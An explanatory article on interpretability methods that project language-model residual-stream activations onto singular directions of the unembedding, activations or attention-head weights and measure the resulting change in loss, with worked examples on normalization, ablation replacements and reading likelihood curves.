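# Projecting residual-stream activations onto singular directions to find where language models carry information

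## The residual stream, singular directions and the loss

Projecting residual-stream activations onto singular directions is a way to study how language models pass information between their layers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model holds one long vector of numbers for each token between its layers, called the residual stream. An experimenter picks some directions in the space of these vectors, deletes the part of each vector that lies outside them, lets the model finish its computation, and measures how much worse it predicts the text. The directions come from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into perpendicular axes ranked by size.

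Little has been written directly about this method. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, applied it to Meta's LLaMA 2 models. In a forum post, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2024) described trying a variant on Llama 3 for a few days and called the outcome "kind of a null result". The most recent work, Xu's (2026) preprint *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, is about the model's last step.

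### How a layer changes the stream

All the models in question are transformers. A token enters as its embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers; in the 70-billion-parameter version it has 8,192 entries and passes through 80. Each layer contains an attention component and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and each of these computes a vector and adds it to the stream. For a token whose vector is x, one layer does this:

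- x′ = x + Attention(norm(x), together with the normalized vectors of earlier tokens)
- x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

The two added vectors are the layer's writes. An attention component consists of many heads in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, and these weights always sum to one. The head then adds to the current token's stream a weighted sum of linear functions of those tokens' vectors. Only heads move information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's width. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

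Since every component only adds, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus all the writes so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built an influential account of transformers on this fact, describing the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one component adds stays there for later ones to use unless some component writes its negative. A single head writes into only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces (a subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding given directions). Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models the input and output token vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves room for other information.

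Projection is worth trying on the premise that different contents travel in different subspaces, so that deleting a subspace should remove some contents and spare the rest. The NeurIPS 2024 paper *Talking Heads* provides some direct evidence for this premise. It describes models writing features into low-dimensional subspaces, from which later layers read them. But the separation can't be clean everywhere. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many signals must share directions. Their worked analysis covers much simpler models, with at most two layers and no MLPs.

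On the same account, rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 4,096 coordinates therefore have no special status, and deleting coordinates 1 to 200 would test an arbitrary choice. An experimenter can get axes that aren't arbitrary from a singular value decomposition of a matrix that acts on the stream, or of a collection of stream vectors, because those axes rotate with the stream.

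Normalization complicates the picture a little. Before a component uses the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each entry. The Llama models use a simpler form, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced. It skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

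RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

and the gᵢ are learned weights. Doubling x leaves the output as it was. Geometrically, every output lies on one ellipsoid that the weights alone determine, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Components therefore receive the direction of the stream vector and lose its length, and what counts about a write is its size relative to everything else in the stream. (It also means that when a projection shortens the vector, the next normalization scales the surviving part back up.)

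### From the last state to the loss

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, 32,000 of them in LLaMA 2. The result is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σₛ exp(ℓₛ)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, if the normalization's scale is held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, one from each write to the residual stream.

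The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would score 10.37 on every token. The unmodified 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 that Cancedda tested averaged 2.47 nats on English web text, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 8.5% for the right token. A rise of 0.1 nats lowers that typical probability by about a tenth.

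NLL depends on which token happened to come next. To measure how far an intervention moved the whole prediction, one uses the KL divergence between the distribution p before it and the distribution p′ after it:

KL(p‖p′) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Xu illustrates this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. Suppose the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and an intervention shifts this to 0.9 for "cup" and 0.1 for "glass". If the next word is "cup", the NLL falls by 0.59 nats; if it is "glass", the NLL rises by 1.61. The KL divergence is 0.51 in either case, which is the average of the two changes weighted by the original probabilities. So the average loss can stay level even when individual predictions change a lot, some for the better and some for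 the worse.

### Singular directions and projection

Take a matrix M with as many columns as the stream has dimensions. Its rows could be the unembedding vectors of the vocabulary, or a few thousand residual-stream vectors recorded while the model processed a text. The singular value decomposition writes it as

M = USVᵀ

The columns of V, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, called right singular vectors or singular directions. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space of M, with one entry per vocabulary token or per recorded token. Since M vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ, a step of length one along vᵢ changes the output of M by a vector of length σᵢ. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values, and so the number of singular directions that affect its output.

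The meaning of a large singular value depends on the matrix. For the unembedding, which Cancedda and Xu decomposed, it means that moving an activation along vᵢ changes the logits a lot. For a stack of recorded vectors, which tailcalled decomposed, it means that the vectors have large components along vᵢ. In both cases, keeping the first k terms gives the closest rank-k approximation of M in squared error, but this does not guarantee that the model's predictions will be preserved.

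To keep only the first k directions of a stream vector, put v₁ to vₖ side by side as the columns of a matrix Vₖ and form the projector

Pₖ = VₖVₖᵀ

Multiplying x by Vₖᵀ gives k numbers, the components of x along each direction. Multiplying those by Vₖ gives a full-sized vector that keeps only the part of x within the span of the k directions and drops everything perpendicular to them. Applying Pₖ again changes nothing, and when k equals the width of the stream, Pₖ is the identity.

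A three-dimensional stream shows this. Let the singular directions be v₁ = (2, 2, 1)/3, v₂ = (−2, 1, 2)/3 and v₃ = (1, −2, 2)/3, which are perpendicular and have length one, and let x = (3, 3, 6). The dot products of x with v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 6, 3 and 3.

| k | Pₖx | Part removed | Squared length kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 4, 2) | (−1, −1, 4) | 36 of 54 |
| 2 | (2, 5, 4) | (1, −2, 2) | 45 of 54 |
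| 3 | (3, 3, 6) | nothing | 54 of 54 |

All three coordinates change at k = 2, even though only one direction is missing, because the singular directions don't line up with the coordinate axes. Now suppose the singular values of M are 10, 5 and 0.1. The three parts of x contribute vectors of length 60, 15 and 0.3 to the output of M, so the third part barely affects that output. But another component of the model might take the dot product of the stream with (1, −2, 2). Ignoring normalization, the result would be 9 for the original x and 0 for P₂x. The singular values rank directions by how much M scales them, and other matrices that use the stream may rank them differently.

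### One pass of the method, and what people want to conclude from it

With these pieces, a whole experiment takes a few lines.

1. Choose a matrix and compute its singular directions.
2. Choose a layer and a number k. Run the model on a text up to that layer, and replace the residual stream there, or one component's write, with its projection by Pₖ.
3. Run the remaining layers as usual and record the average NLL on the text.
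4. Repeat for other values of k, and for other layers if wanted.

Plotting the loss against k, the number of leading directions kept, gives a likelihood curve. The curve must end at the unmodified model's loss, because the projection changes nothing when k equals the full width. Instead of keeping a growing set of leading directions, one can keep or delete a band from anywhere in the ranking. Cancedda used twenty bands, each with 5% of the directions, or 256 per band in the 13-billion-parameter model. In another variation, tailcalled projected the writes at every layer at once, but not the residual stream they are added to.

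The choice to decompose the unembedding matrix goes back to the logit lens, a technique from 2020. The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model had ended there, and looks at which tokens score highest. These early predictions tend to approach the final one smoothly from layer to layer. However, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so they trained a separate correction for each layer. One difficulty they name is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

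Cancedda started from a limitation of the logit lens. It tends to miss anything in the residual stream that lies along the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values, because those components barely change the logits. Later attention heads and MLPs have their own matrices, so they can still use these components. Deleting the components and measuring the change in loss is a way to find out whether they matter.

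All these experiments aim to find where in the residual stream a model carries the information it uses for prediction, but a rise in loss after directions are removed does not by itself show that the information was in them. In tailcalled's post, the loss on a short passage about the meaning of life returned to its unmodified level once 1,886 of the 4,096 directions were in place. Those directions, taken in order of singular value from activations on the same passage, were therefore enough to match the original loss on it. Although tailcalled took this to imply that the network "needs" around 2000 dimensions to produce that text, another set of 1,000 might also have been enough, and some of the 1,886 may have contributed nothing.

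A rise in the loss after directions are removed shows that the model depends on them, but not what it uses them for. Cancedda had thought that models might use the smallest directions to hold long-range facts about a text, where they wouldn't interfere with next-token prediction. The loss did rise when he removed those directions, but he traced the main cause to the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives surplus attention from the heads. The model depended heavily on the smallest directions, mostly because they help to mark this token rather than because they store information about the text.

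A flat loss curve also does not show that a subspace carries no information. The same information may be stored in two places, so that removing either copy alone does not raise the loss. The information may also matter only rarely. If a fact is needed for one token in 500, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

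## Building the projection and applying it to a model

The experimenter has to choose which matrix supplies the directions, which directions to keep, where in the model to apply the filter, and what to replace the deleted part with. Published experiments differ on all four, and a different choice can change the curve even if the model and the text stay the same.

### Directions from weights and from activations

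The unembedding's singular directions depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every text and layer, and one can compute them without running the model. Cancedda chose this matrix on the intuition that it is a common ground for all the model's components. He also decomposed the embedding matrix, which holds the vectors that tokens have when they enter the stream, and its singular values fall off differently. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the unembedding has one very large singular value, then a long tail that declines only at the very end. The embedding's largest singular value is only twice its second, and more large ones follow. The bottom bands of the two matrices are different subspaces, and a component can write mostly into one and hardly at all into the other.

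*HARP* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, splits hidden states along the unembedding's singular directions into a "reasoning" subspace, where the singular values are zero, and a "semantic" subspace, which contains all the other directions. Taken literally, this definition would leave the reasoning subspace empty in Llama-3.1-8B, where Xu found no near-zero singular values. In the ten models Xu examined, the squared singular values in the bottom band average 0.31 to 0.41 of the overall mean, so they are small but far from zero. The experimenter therefore has to choose a cutoff to split the directions. The names "reasoning" and "semantic" also assume a difference in function that an experiment would have to establish.

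Directions computed from recorded activations depend on the data. For a single text, tailcalled stacked the vectors for all tokens and all 32 layers into one matrix. A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has rows. The passage about the meaning of life has roughly 70 tokens, which gives about 2,300 rows, so at most about 2,300 directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream can capture anything in the recorded vectors. Stacking all the layers also assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 3 and at layer 30, and tailcalled named this assumption as a possible reason for the null result.

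Long vectors dominate such a decomposition, because singular values measure total squared length. Suppose a stack holds 500 token vectors, where the attention sink's vector has length 50 and the others each have length 1. The sink contributes 2,500 to the total squared length and the other vectors together contribute 499, so the leading direction will point almost exactly along the sink's vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens in practice. It reports that projecting the sink's subspace out of attention outputs lowered the largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance in most layers, towards the level expected from pure noise. A leading direction fitted to activations may therefore mostly indicate the presence of one token.

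The recording site also matters. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compared the singular values of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, only 74.7% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest one, compared with 100% for the other two. The paper attributes much of the difference to the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the stream. Deleting the quarter of directions with the smallest singular values would remove very little of the attention outputs and noticeably more of the others.

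A single text is a small sample. For a whole corpus, one can record N vectors as the rows of X and form the second-moment matrix

C = XᵀX / N

The eigenvectors of C are the right singular vectors of X, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by N. C has only as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions, so a program can compute it in batches without holding all of X in memory. The method is principal component analysis (PCA) without the usual subtraction of the mean. If the mean vector is long, the first direction will mostly point along it. Subtracting the mean first ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them.

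Xu used the same shortcut for the unembedding, accumulating WᵀW over blocks of vocabulary rows in 64-bit arithmetic. High precision is needed because forming WᵀW squares the singular values. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors can obscure singular values of W below a few ten-thousandths of the largest.

### Folding and centring

The stream reaches the unembedding only through the final normalization, with its learned weights gᵢ. If W_out is the stored unembedding matrix, the logits of an RMSNorm model are

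ℓ = W_out diag(g) x / RMS(x)

Apart from the division by a single number, the matrix that acts on x is W_out diag(g). Multiplying the weights g into W_out is called folding, and both Cancedda and Xu do it. Without folding, the singular directions would be axes of the reweighted vector, which generally differ from the axes along which the stream itself moves the logits most or least.

Folding reveals directions that have almost no effect on the logits. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a few of the weights gᵢ are close to zero, which produces two near-zero singular values in the 8-billion-parameter model and three in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These few directions carried 43% and 38%, respectively, of the squared length of Xu's changes within the bottom band. One should look for such directions before comparing a band with random directions of the same length, since much of that length may barely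 affect the logits.

Centring removes something else that can't affect the prediction. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a stream of two dimensions, with unembedding vectors (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0). The first singular direction is (1, 0), with a singular value of 17.3, and the second is (0, 1), with 1.4. But a step along (1, 0) adds 10 to every logit and leaves all the probabilities as they were. Subtracting the average row, (10, 0), from each row gives (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Now (0, 1) comes first and (1, 0) has singular value zero, which is the right order if one cares about predictions. In matrix form, with V tokens and 1 for a column of ones, this is

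W = (I − 11ᵀ/V) W_out diag(g)

In models with LayerNorm, one more direction has no effect, because the normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Xu therefore dropped that direction, leaving 2,047 singular directions for Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional stream. Cancedda decomposed the uncentred matrix, whose first singular direction closely tracks token frequency.

The main result mostly holds without centring or folding the matrix, but the size of the effect varies. When Xu repeated the main comparison with a folded but uncentred matrix, changes in the bottom band still moved the logits less, and changed the prediction more, than random changes of equal length in all ten models. With the raw matrix, this held in every model except the smallest, Pythia-70M. In Qwen3-8B, bottom-band changes based on the raw matrix raised the loss by 3.4 nats more than random changes did, the largest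 gap in any comparison of this kind.

### Why experimenters delete bands

If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. The matrix stretches every direction in the plane of the two vectors by the same factor, so any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane works equally well. When the values are merely close, the decomposition is unique in theory, but a little noise can rotate the axes substantially. If the squared singular values are 4.01 and 4.00, and noise puts 0.005 into the off-diagonal entry of MᵀM that links the two directions, the axes rotate by 22.5 degrees. With squared singular values of 5 and 4, the same noise would rotate them by about 0.3 degrees.

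Most of the unembedding's singular values are close to their neighbours, so it makes little sense to ask what the 3,000th direction carries by itself. The subspace spanned by a group of neighbouring directions is much more stable, because its projector, the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the group, stays the same however the axes rotate within it. This is a good reason to delete directions in bands.

However, it doesn't help at the edges of a band. The 5% cutoff is a convention. In every model Xu tested, the largest singular value in the bottom band is within 0.3% of the next one above it, so noise could swap some directions across the boundary. Narrower bands would locate an effect more precisely, as Cancedda proposed for the bottom of the spectrum, but a larger share of each band would lie near an unstable edge.

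### The directions of a single attention head

One can also take the directions from the weights of one attention head. A head sets its attention weights by scoring pairs of tokens. If r is the vector of the current token and s that of an earlier one (both normalized), the score is rᵀΩs, where Ω, the QK matrix, combines the head's query and key weights. Its singular value decomposition splits the score into separate terms:

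rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · s)

A term is large only if the current token has a large component along uₖ and the earlier token has a large component along vₖ, both of which are directions in the residual stream. The head's output to the stream then depends on another matrix, called OV or VO, which combines the head's value and output weights. When vectors are written as rows, the head reads from this matrix's left singular vectors and writes to its right singular vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains this for CLIP, a model of images and text.

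Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS paper, decomposed both kinds of matrix, together with the MLP weights, in GPT-2 Small. Components in that model also add constant offsets (biases). The authors appended a 1 to every vector and an extra row or column to the matrices, so that the decomposition covers the offsets too. A QK matrix then has 64 nonzero singular values and an OV matrix 65. Each direction received a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution, and an optimizer adjusted the masks to minimize

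KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ m

The KL term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original model's, and the other term pushes as many masks as possible towards zero. The experimenter here doesn't decide in advance that large singular values matter most.

When the model had to complete sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", keeping about 9% of the directions gave a KL divergence of 0.21 nats and lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. When it had to choose the pronoun that fits a person's gender, keeping only about 3% lowered accuracy by two points. The selected directions preserved the predictions much better than those with the largest singular values or those chosen at random. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of removing more than 95% of the directions as minimal. That seems generous for their third task, completing a number that has to be larger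 than an earlier one, where the score for exact agreement was only 0.33.

In one head that earlier work had linked to the sentence task, the seventh direction separated people's names from action words. Names averaged +3.5 along it, while words like "went" and "gave" averaged −4.4. Another direction responded to names in general, and the first direction responded almost only to the opening token of a sequence. Ahmad and colleagues admit that they have no formal reason to expect singular vectors to match separate functions. The tests cover only one small model.

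The preprint *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines why a head's singular vectors might match the features it uses. The researchers trained a toy model in which each token is a sum of feature vectors from a known set of 20 in 10 dimensions. A single head had to attend whenever feature 0 was present in the current token and feature 1 in the earlier one. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose left vector lay along feature 0 and whose right vector lay along feature 1. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 40 relevant features lined up with singular vectors. The features had become nearly perpendicular to one another during training, as they must for several of them to match singular vectors, which are always perpendicular. The researchers also proved that for a single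 pair the alignment is exact when the features spread evenly over all directions, and approximate when the features overlap only a little.

Nobody knows the true feature vectors of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, only a few terms of the sum above should account for its attention, which they measured as the attended token's score minus the average score of the others. In the Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had identified for the sentence task, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for this difference, and the number fell during training. This concentration in a few vectors disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so low rank cannot explain it. At least in these heads, the individual vectors are not arbitrary axes within a stable span.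 Instability may be worse in other heads, since *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small the singular values of QK matrices are more uniform in the middle layers than in the early ones.

In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from a head's smallest singular values, so a filter that kept only the head's leading directions would often discard the ones it depends on. Each head also has its own singular basis, so deleting a direction that one head doesn't use may remove information that another head uses. The evidence from head weights therefore gives some support for treating a head's singular vectors as candidate features of that head, but hardly any for treating the unembedding's singular vectors as the natural axes of the whole residual stream.

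### Four filters and one that isn't a projector

For the whole stream, Cancedda built his spectral filters from his twenty bands, numbered from the largest singular values (1) to the smallest (20). Let V(j:k) be the matrix whose columns are all the singular directions in bands j to k. The projector onto their span is

Φ(j:k) = V(j:k) V(j:k)ᵀ

The other filters combine such projectors. The subscripts u and e stand for the unembedding and the embedding. The last column is for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

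| Filter | Formula | What passes through | Dimensions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested | Φ(1:k) | Bands 1 to k | 256k |
| Single-band removal | I − Φ(b:b) | Everything except band b | 4,864 |
| Tail-preserving | Ω(k) = Φ(1:k) + Φ(20:20) | Bands 1 to k and band 20 | 256(k + 1) |
| Double | Ψ(k) = I − Φe(k+1:20) Φu(k+1:20) | Everything except a double projection | No simple count |

At k = 19, the nested filter removes only the bottom band. At smaller k it removes other bands too, so a high loss may come entirely from losing the bottom band and not from losing the middle of the spectrum. The tail-preserving filter Ω avoids this problem by always keeping the bottom band, band 20. Cancedda introduced it after finding that the model's attention sink depends on that band. Ω(14), for example, keeps 15 bands and removes the other five, or 25% of the directions.

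Ψ was meant to remove only what is small for the embedding and the unembedding alike. Cancedda writes vectors as rows, so his filter turns x into x − xΦeΦu. It projects x onto the tail of the embedding, projects the result onto the tail of the unembedding, and subtracts what is left. (With column vectors, the factors swap places. For the other filters the convention makes no difference, because they are symmetric.)

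The product of two projectors is generally not a projector. Take a plane in which the embedding's tail is the line along (1, 1) and the unembedding's tail is the line along (1, 0), and let x = (1, 1). Projecting x onto the first line leaves (1, 1), and projecting that onto the second gives (1, 0). The filter subtracts this result from x and returns (0, 1). If Ψ were a projector, applying the filter again would change nothing. But (0, 1) projects to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0.5, 0), so the filter now returns (−0.5, 1). This vector is longer than (0, 1), which can't happen with an orthogonal projection.

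The filter Ψ would be a projector if ΦeΦu = ΦuΦe. This holds when the two tails coincide, in which case Ψ deletes exactly the common subspace, and when they are perpendicular, in which case Ψ leaves every vector unchanged. Between these cases, Ψ shrinks some directions without deleting them. It sends a vector x to zero only if xΦeΦu = x. Since neither projection can lengthen a vector, both must leave x unchanged, so x must lie in both tails. Two 256-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space usually share only the zero vector, unless training has aligned them. If the tails share only the zero vector, Ψ(19) deletes no direction.

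Cancedda mentions that Ψ retains more information than the other filters at the same k. This matters when reading a plot with all of them on the same horizontal axis, because 95% for Ψ means that the filter works with the last 5% of each matrix, not that 5% of the dimensions are removed.

It is also possible to build a projector that isn't orthogonal. For a test of compression, Xu factored the second-moment matrix of calibration states, taken about their mean, as SSᵀ and used

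P = S V_d V_dᵀ S⁻¹

to pick out the part to remove, where V_d holds the eigenvectors of SᵀWᵀWS with the smallest eigenvalues. Applying P twice is the same as applying it once, so it is a projector, but the part it removes is not perpendicular to the part that stays. The idea is to take account of where the states actually vary as well as how strongly the unembedding responds.

### Where to put the filter

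A filter applied to every token's residual stream after a complete layer acts on everything that later layers receive from earlier ones. It removes the chosen directions from the embedding and all earlier writes at once, but only at that depth, so later components can write into those directions again. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) intervened at four consecutive layers at a time, which keeps a component in the next layer from undoing the intervention.

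Filtering only what one component writes is a much narrower test. The rest of the stream is left unfiltered, so a flat curve may only mean that other components write the same thing. Cancedda filtered the MLPs' outputs this way, one MLP at a time. The weights show which components can write along a direction, even before the model is run. For a matrix that maps into the stream, Cancedda computed how strongly its rows project onto each singular direction of the unembedding. The profiles varied a great deal, and some heads and MLPs had weights suited to writing mainly into the bottom band. The weights only show what a component could write, so the filter is still needed to test whether it matters on real text.

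The experimenter also has to choose which tokens to filter. The sink token behaves so differently from the rest that filtering all tokens at once makes it hard to separate the effect of filtering the sink from the effect of filtering the others. Cancedda therefore also ran the filter on Token 0 alone, and Kuleshova and colleagues left the first token unchanged in every experiment.

The following procedure gives one full map of the loss, by layer and number of bands, for nested filters on the stream.

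```
W = W_out · diag(g)                       # fold in the normalization weight
W = W − (average row of W)                # centre over the vocabulary
V = eigenvectors of WᵀW, largest eigenvalue first
edge(k) = round(k · d / 20)               # d = width of the stream

total(layer, k) = 0 for all layers and k
for each text:
    run the unmodified model and store the stream X after every layer
    for layer = 1 to L:
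        for k = 1 to 20:
            Vk = first edge(k) columns of V
            X′ = X(layer) · Vk · Vkᵀ      # one row per token
            run layers (layer + 1) to L on X′
            apply the final normalization and the unembedding
            total(layer, k) += sum of −log p(next token)

loss(layer, k) = total(layer, k) / number of predicted tokens
check: loss(layer, 20) = loss of the unmodified model, for every layer
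```

With the streams stored, the program doesn't have to recompute the layers below the filter. Even so, the map for a 40-layer model takes 760 filtered evaluations of the whole dataset, not counting k = 20. Cancedda used 405 short texts totaling 13,268 tokens. A map for the largest model took up to four hours on machines with up to eight A100 GPUs.

tailcalled chose the most drastic site, every write in every layer:

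output = input + f(input) P

The filter leaves each layer's input unchanged and projects only what the layer adds onto the chosen subspace. The part of the stream outside that subspace therefore stays the same as in the embedding x₀, however many layers follow. If f is a complete Llama layer, the MLP inside it also receives the attention component's unfiltered output.

Errors compound in this design. The first layer loses the part of its write outside the subspace. The second layer then computes from an altered input, so its write is different even before the filter cuts it. Let δ be the difference between the modified and the original stream (as a row), and J the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes f. One layer takes δ to approximately

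δ + δJP − f(x)(I − P)

The last term is the new deletion. The middle term is the layer's response to errors from earlier layers, which can enlarge or partly cancel them depending on J. Suppose each deletion adds an error of size 1 in the same direction and each layer enlarges the existing error by 10%. After 32 layers the error is about 201, compared with 32 without the enlargement. A high loss here may therefore come from many small deletions that wouldn't matter alone. One curve covers all the layers together, so it can't show which of them depended on the deleted directions.

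### What fills the gap

The simplest way to delete a component is to set it to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for it. Suppose the stream's component along some direction averages 10 over many texts, with a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero shifts the stream by about 10 whatever the text. Later parts of the model may rely on that constant 10 much as they would on a bias, so the loss could rise even if the direction carried no information about the text.

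Replacing the component with its average avoids this. If P_b projects onto the band to remove and μ is the mean vector over a separate set of texts, the new vector is

x − P_b(x − μ)

Xu computed the mean μ from 512 documents and measured the effects of the replacement on 1,024 others. The replacement gives every document the same average component in the band, so it removes only the differences between documents there. At the model's last step, if the normalization's scale is held fixed, the replacement changes the logits in the same way as removing the band from the unembedding and adding a constant to each logit.

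One can also replace the component with the corresponding one from another text, using x − P_b(x − x′), where x′ is the donor's vector. In the example above, the average squared change is 101 for zero, 1 for the mean and 2 for an independent donor. Because the three replacements change the vector by different amounts, comparing their losses without accounting for the length of the change would be misleading.

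Cancedda exchanged components between texts at the same layer and token position. Token 0 has nothing before it, so its vector is identical in every text and the exchange leaves it intact. The exchange was therefore a good way to separate the sink from everything else in the bottom band. Kuleshova and colleagues did the same with artificial sequences of equal length. For natural texts, which differ in length, they instead shuffled the bottom-band components among the positions of a single text, always excluding the first. Shuffling also disturbs information about word order, which may cause some of the damage. To control for general damage, they also shuffled components along directions from the middle of the spectrum, choosing the number of directions so that the loss on ordinary text rose by the same amount.

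Ahmad and colleagues took their replacement from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version of the original with a different correct answer. The two prompts share much of their text, so the replacement mainly removes what distinguishes the right answer. For the QK matrices, they shrank the masked directions instead, because mixing two inputs inside one attention score could make unrelated tokens look similar, and the optimizer might then discard a useful direction.

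A donor's component is realistic on its own, but the combined vector may not be, because the rest of it comes from another text and the model may never have produced the two parts together.

### Rescaling by the next normalization

Projecting out a direction also rescales the remaining ones, because the model normalizes the vector before passing it to the next component. For example, deleting the first coordinate of x = (6, 2, 2, 2) halves the root mean square, from √12 ≈ 3.46 to √3 ≈ 1.73, so normalization makes the other three coordinates twice as large as they would be without the deletion. In general, deleting a share f of the squared length multiplies the remaining normalized coordinates by 1/√(1 − f). In this example f = 36/48 = 3/4, so the factor is 2.

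The next table compares some ways to handle this. We set all normalization weights to 1 and assume the first coordinate has a mean of 5.

| Treatment | Vector in the stream | Vector after normalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (6, 2, 2, 2) | (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
| Set to zero | (0, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15) |
| Set to zero, then restore the length | (0, 4, 4, 4) | (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15) |
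| Set to zero, with the original scale | (0, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
| Replace with the mean | (5, 2, 2, 2) | (1.64, 0.66, 0.66, 0.66) |

Kuleshova and colleagues restored the length after each exchange to keep the scale of the activations unchanged. As the table shows, this does not prevent the doubling at the next normalization, but it does preserve the balance between the stream and later writes. If the next layer adds (0, 0, 0, 2), that write makes up half of the last coordinate of the shortened stream, but only a third if the length has been restored. The problem was probably milder in their experiments than in this example, because they always replaced the removed component with another of the same kind.

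Deletion to zero does the most harm at the sink token. In LLaMA 2, this token's vector lies almost entirely in the bottom band throughout the middle layers. If the band holds 99% of the vector's squared length, deleting it makes the remainder ten times as large after normalization. Components that read from this token then lose the signal they depended on and receive a greatly enlarged signal that was previously negligible.

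At the output, rescaling changes the model's confidence. If the deleted part had no effect on the logits but made up three quarters of the squared length, all the logits would double. A probability of 0.73 for one of two tokens would rise to 0.88, although the deletion removed no information about the tokens. To rule this out, Xu kept the scale of the final normalization at its original value in the main experiments, then repeated them with the scale recomputed. In every model, the bottom band still changed the prediction more than random changes of equal length. The same precaution is harder to interpret in a middle layer. One could reuse the recorded scales in all the later normalizations, but after a few layers they would belong to a stream quite different from the one the model is processing.

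## Reading a likelihood curve

A likelihood curve starts on the left, where the filter keeps no directions, and ends at the unmodified model's loss. When the filter acts on what one component writes to the residual stream, keeping no directions amounts to deleting the component, so the curve's total height shows how much deleting it raises the loss. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, Cancedda found that filtering the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 (counting from 0) had far larger effects than filtering any other MLP. The other MLPs' curves are nearly flat by comparison and have little shape to interpret.

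### What the shapes can mean

A steady fall in loss as singular directions are added back can mean that the model uses many of them a little each, or that it uses a single direction spread across many of them. Suppose the model stores a number along one direction w, and w has equal components on all 4,096 singular directions. After a projection onto the first k of them, a part of the model that reads along w gets only k/4,096 of the number (ignoring normalization), so the signal returns gradually as k increases.

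Averaging over texts can also hide sudden changes. If each of 20 texts depends on a different band, and restoring that band lowers the text's loss by 3 nats, the average curve falls steadily by 0.15 nats per band. Curves for individual texts would show the sudden drops.

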